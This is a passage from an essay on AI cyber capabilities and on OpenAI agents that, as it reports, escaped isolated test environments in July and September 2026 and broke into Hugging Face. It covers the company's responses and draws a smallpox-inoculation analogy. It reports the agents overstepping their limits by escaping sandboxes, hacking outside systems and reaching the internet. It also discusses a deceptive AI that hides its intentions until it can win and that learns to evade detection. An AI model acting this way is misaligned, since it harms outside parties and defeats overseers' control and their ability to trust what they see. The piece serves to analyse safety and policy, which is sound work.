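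AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to a little under five months, and in May it found that the newest models were ahead of both trends.

Defenders were slow to repair flaws even before these models appeared. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In 2023, attackers took an average of 5 days to exploit a flaw after a repair became available, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019, according to the security company Mandiant.

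AI can speed up the writing of software repairs. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and fix software flaws. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws the organizers had not planted.

Checking and installing repairs takes longer. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old, and that over 99 percent of them were still unfixed. Much of this backlog was new. People also had to check the reports before passing them on, and volunteers maintain much of the affected software.

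Anthropic first offered the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. It had good reason to limit access, since the model could also be used for attacks, and protecting widely used software also protects the people who use it. But Anthropic still decided who got a scarce defense first, as those who controlled the smallpox vaccine did in 1832.

### The Hugging Face incident and its aftermath

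In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and believe the agents were looking for solutions to the test. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests.

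The incident is a fair test of whether people learn from a small failure, because the damage was limited, the cause soon became public, and OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent a repeat.

Fifteen states soon demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In a letter of 4 August, they complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its isolation, internet restrictions and monitoring.

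On 20 September, after some of this work, another agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it next set its own agents to look for ways out, and they escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training on 1 October. It also said that its agents had found no easy way to get online undetected by its monitoring systems, which does not rule out a harder way.

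By late October two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. (NDTV dates the September escape to the 2nd, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun on the 20th.)

OpenAI's most important new rule is that its frontier models must train without internet access, so they train on stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company plans to keep this rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained what those safeguards would be. The rule covers only training and most testing, and many of the finished models are meant to use the internet for customers.

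| Response | What followed |
|---|---|
| Stronger isolation after July | Another agent escaped on 20 September |
| Pause in training | It ended after 11 days |
| Tests by OpenAI's own agents | They found new ways out, which OpenAI repaired |
| Review by METR and Redwood | They found further vulnerabilities |
| Training without internet access | OpenAI gave no conditions for ending it |
| California's lawsuit | The state filed it on 16 November, and no court has tested its claims |

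OpenAI got better at noticing trouble but made less progress on preventing escapes. In July its agents were active for days, and Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. In September, if California's account is right, OpenAI noticed within minutes and people stopped the run about two hours later. The incidents were different, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but this is still a large improvement in ten weeks.

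Other organizations can learn only from incidents they hear about. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The claim is unproven, and not all of the incidents were successful attacks. OpenAI had privately warned more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so some of those affected knew more than the public did.

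In the Hugging Face breach, safeguards hindered the defenders more than the attackers. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said at the Slush conference in Helsinki that safety limits had stopped closed commercial models from analyzing the attack. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that his team had to use an open model, which it could adapt and run itself. OpenAI says the main model in the breach was running with reduced safeguards.

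### Whether small failures are enough

Before vaccination, doctors could protect people from smallpox by inoculation, which meant putting a little fluid from a smallpox sore under a healthy person's skin. This usually caused a mild case followed by immunity. Mark and Rigau-Pérez put the death rate from inoculation in the late eighteenth century at less than 0.2 percent, against 15 to 33 percent for naturally caught smallpox. Critics objected that inoculation could spread the disease.

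An AI company does something similar to inoculation when it has its own agents attack its systems. The agents find a weakness under supervision, and engineers fix it before a more dangerous system can use it. This is the best argument for learning from small failures. Each incident does little damage, the repair can protect many machines, and defenders can use better AI tools as they arrive. But the July incident began as a test of the agents' ability to attack, which shows that the critics of inoculation also had a point.

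One weakness in the argument is that AI systems keep changing. A Mexican who survived smallpox in 1520 was still protected in 1538 because the virus was nearly the same. An AI company may replace a model within months, and its successor may find ways around defenses that held the earlier one. AISI's estimates give a rough idea of how much attack skill could grow while people respond:

Growth in task length = 2^(time to respond ÷ doubling time)

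| Response | Time | Growth if length doubles every 8 months | Growth if length doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's repairs, from the end of the July attack to 1 October | 80 days | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| California's lawsuit, from the end of the attack to filing | 126 days | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| A new law or court ruling that takes three years (an assumption) | 3 years | 23 times | about 150 times |

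The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into more danger, and nobody knows how long the trend toward longer tasks will last. But engineers who respond within weeks or a few months face models only somewhat better than those that caused the incident. By the time a law that takes three years comes into force, the systems it was written for may be long out of date. A general rule, such as a duty to report every escape, would stay useful longer than one that lists particular weaknesses.

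Experience with one kind of failure may also be little help against another. People who had survived smallpox still died of cocoliztli, and better isolation of training runs would not stop an AI system from gaining power through officials who trusted its advice. People could also be overconfident, as Rush was about yellow fever in Philadelphia.

The hardest case for the defenders is a system that hides its intentions. Unlike smallpox, an AI system that understood its situation could wait to act until it was likely to win, and behave well until then, so its developers would have no small failures to learn from. If they retrained a model every time they caught it misbehaving, they might make it safer or they might teach it to avoid getting caught, and their test results would look much the same either way.

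The agents in July did not behave like such a system. Wolf's team noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. Failures like this probably do make people safer against careless systems and against people who misuse AI, because the repairs work whatever the attacker's motive. They protect less against a patient attacker, though it would still have to get past whatever defenses people had built by then.
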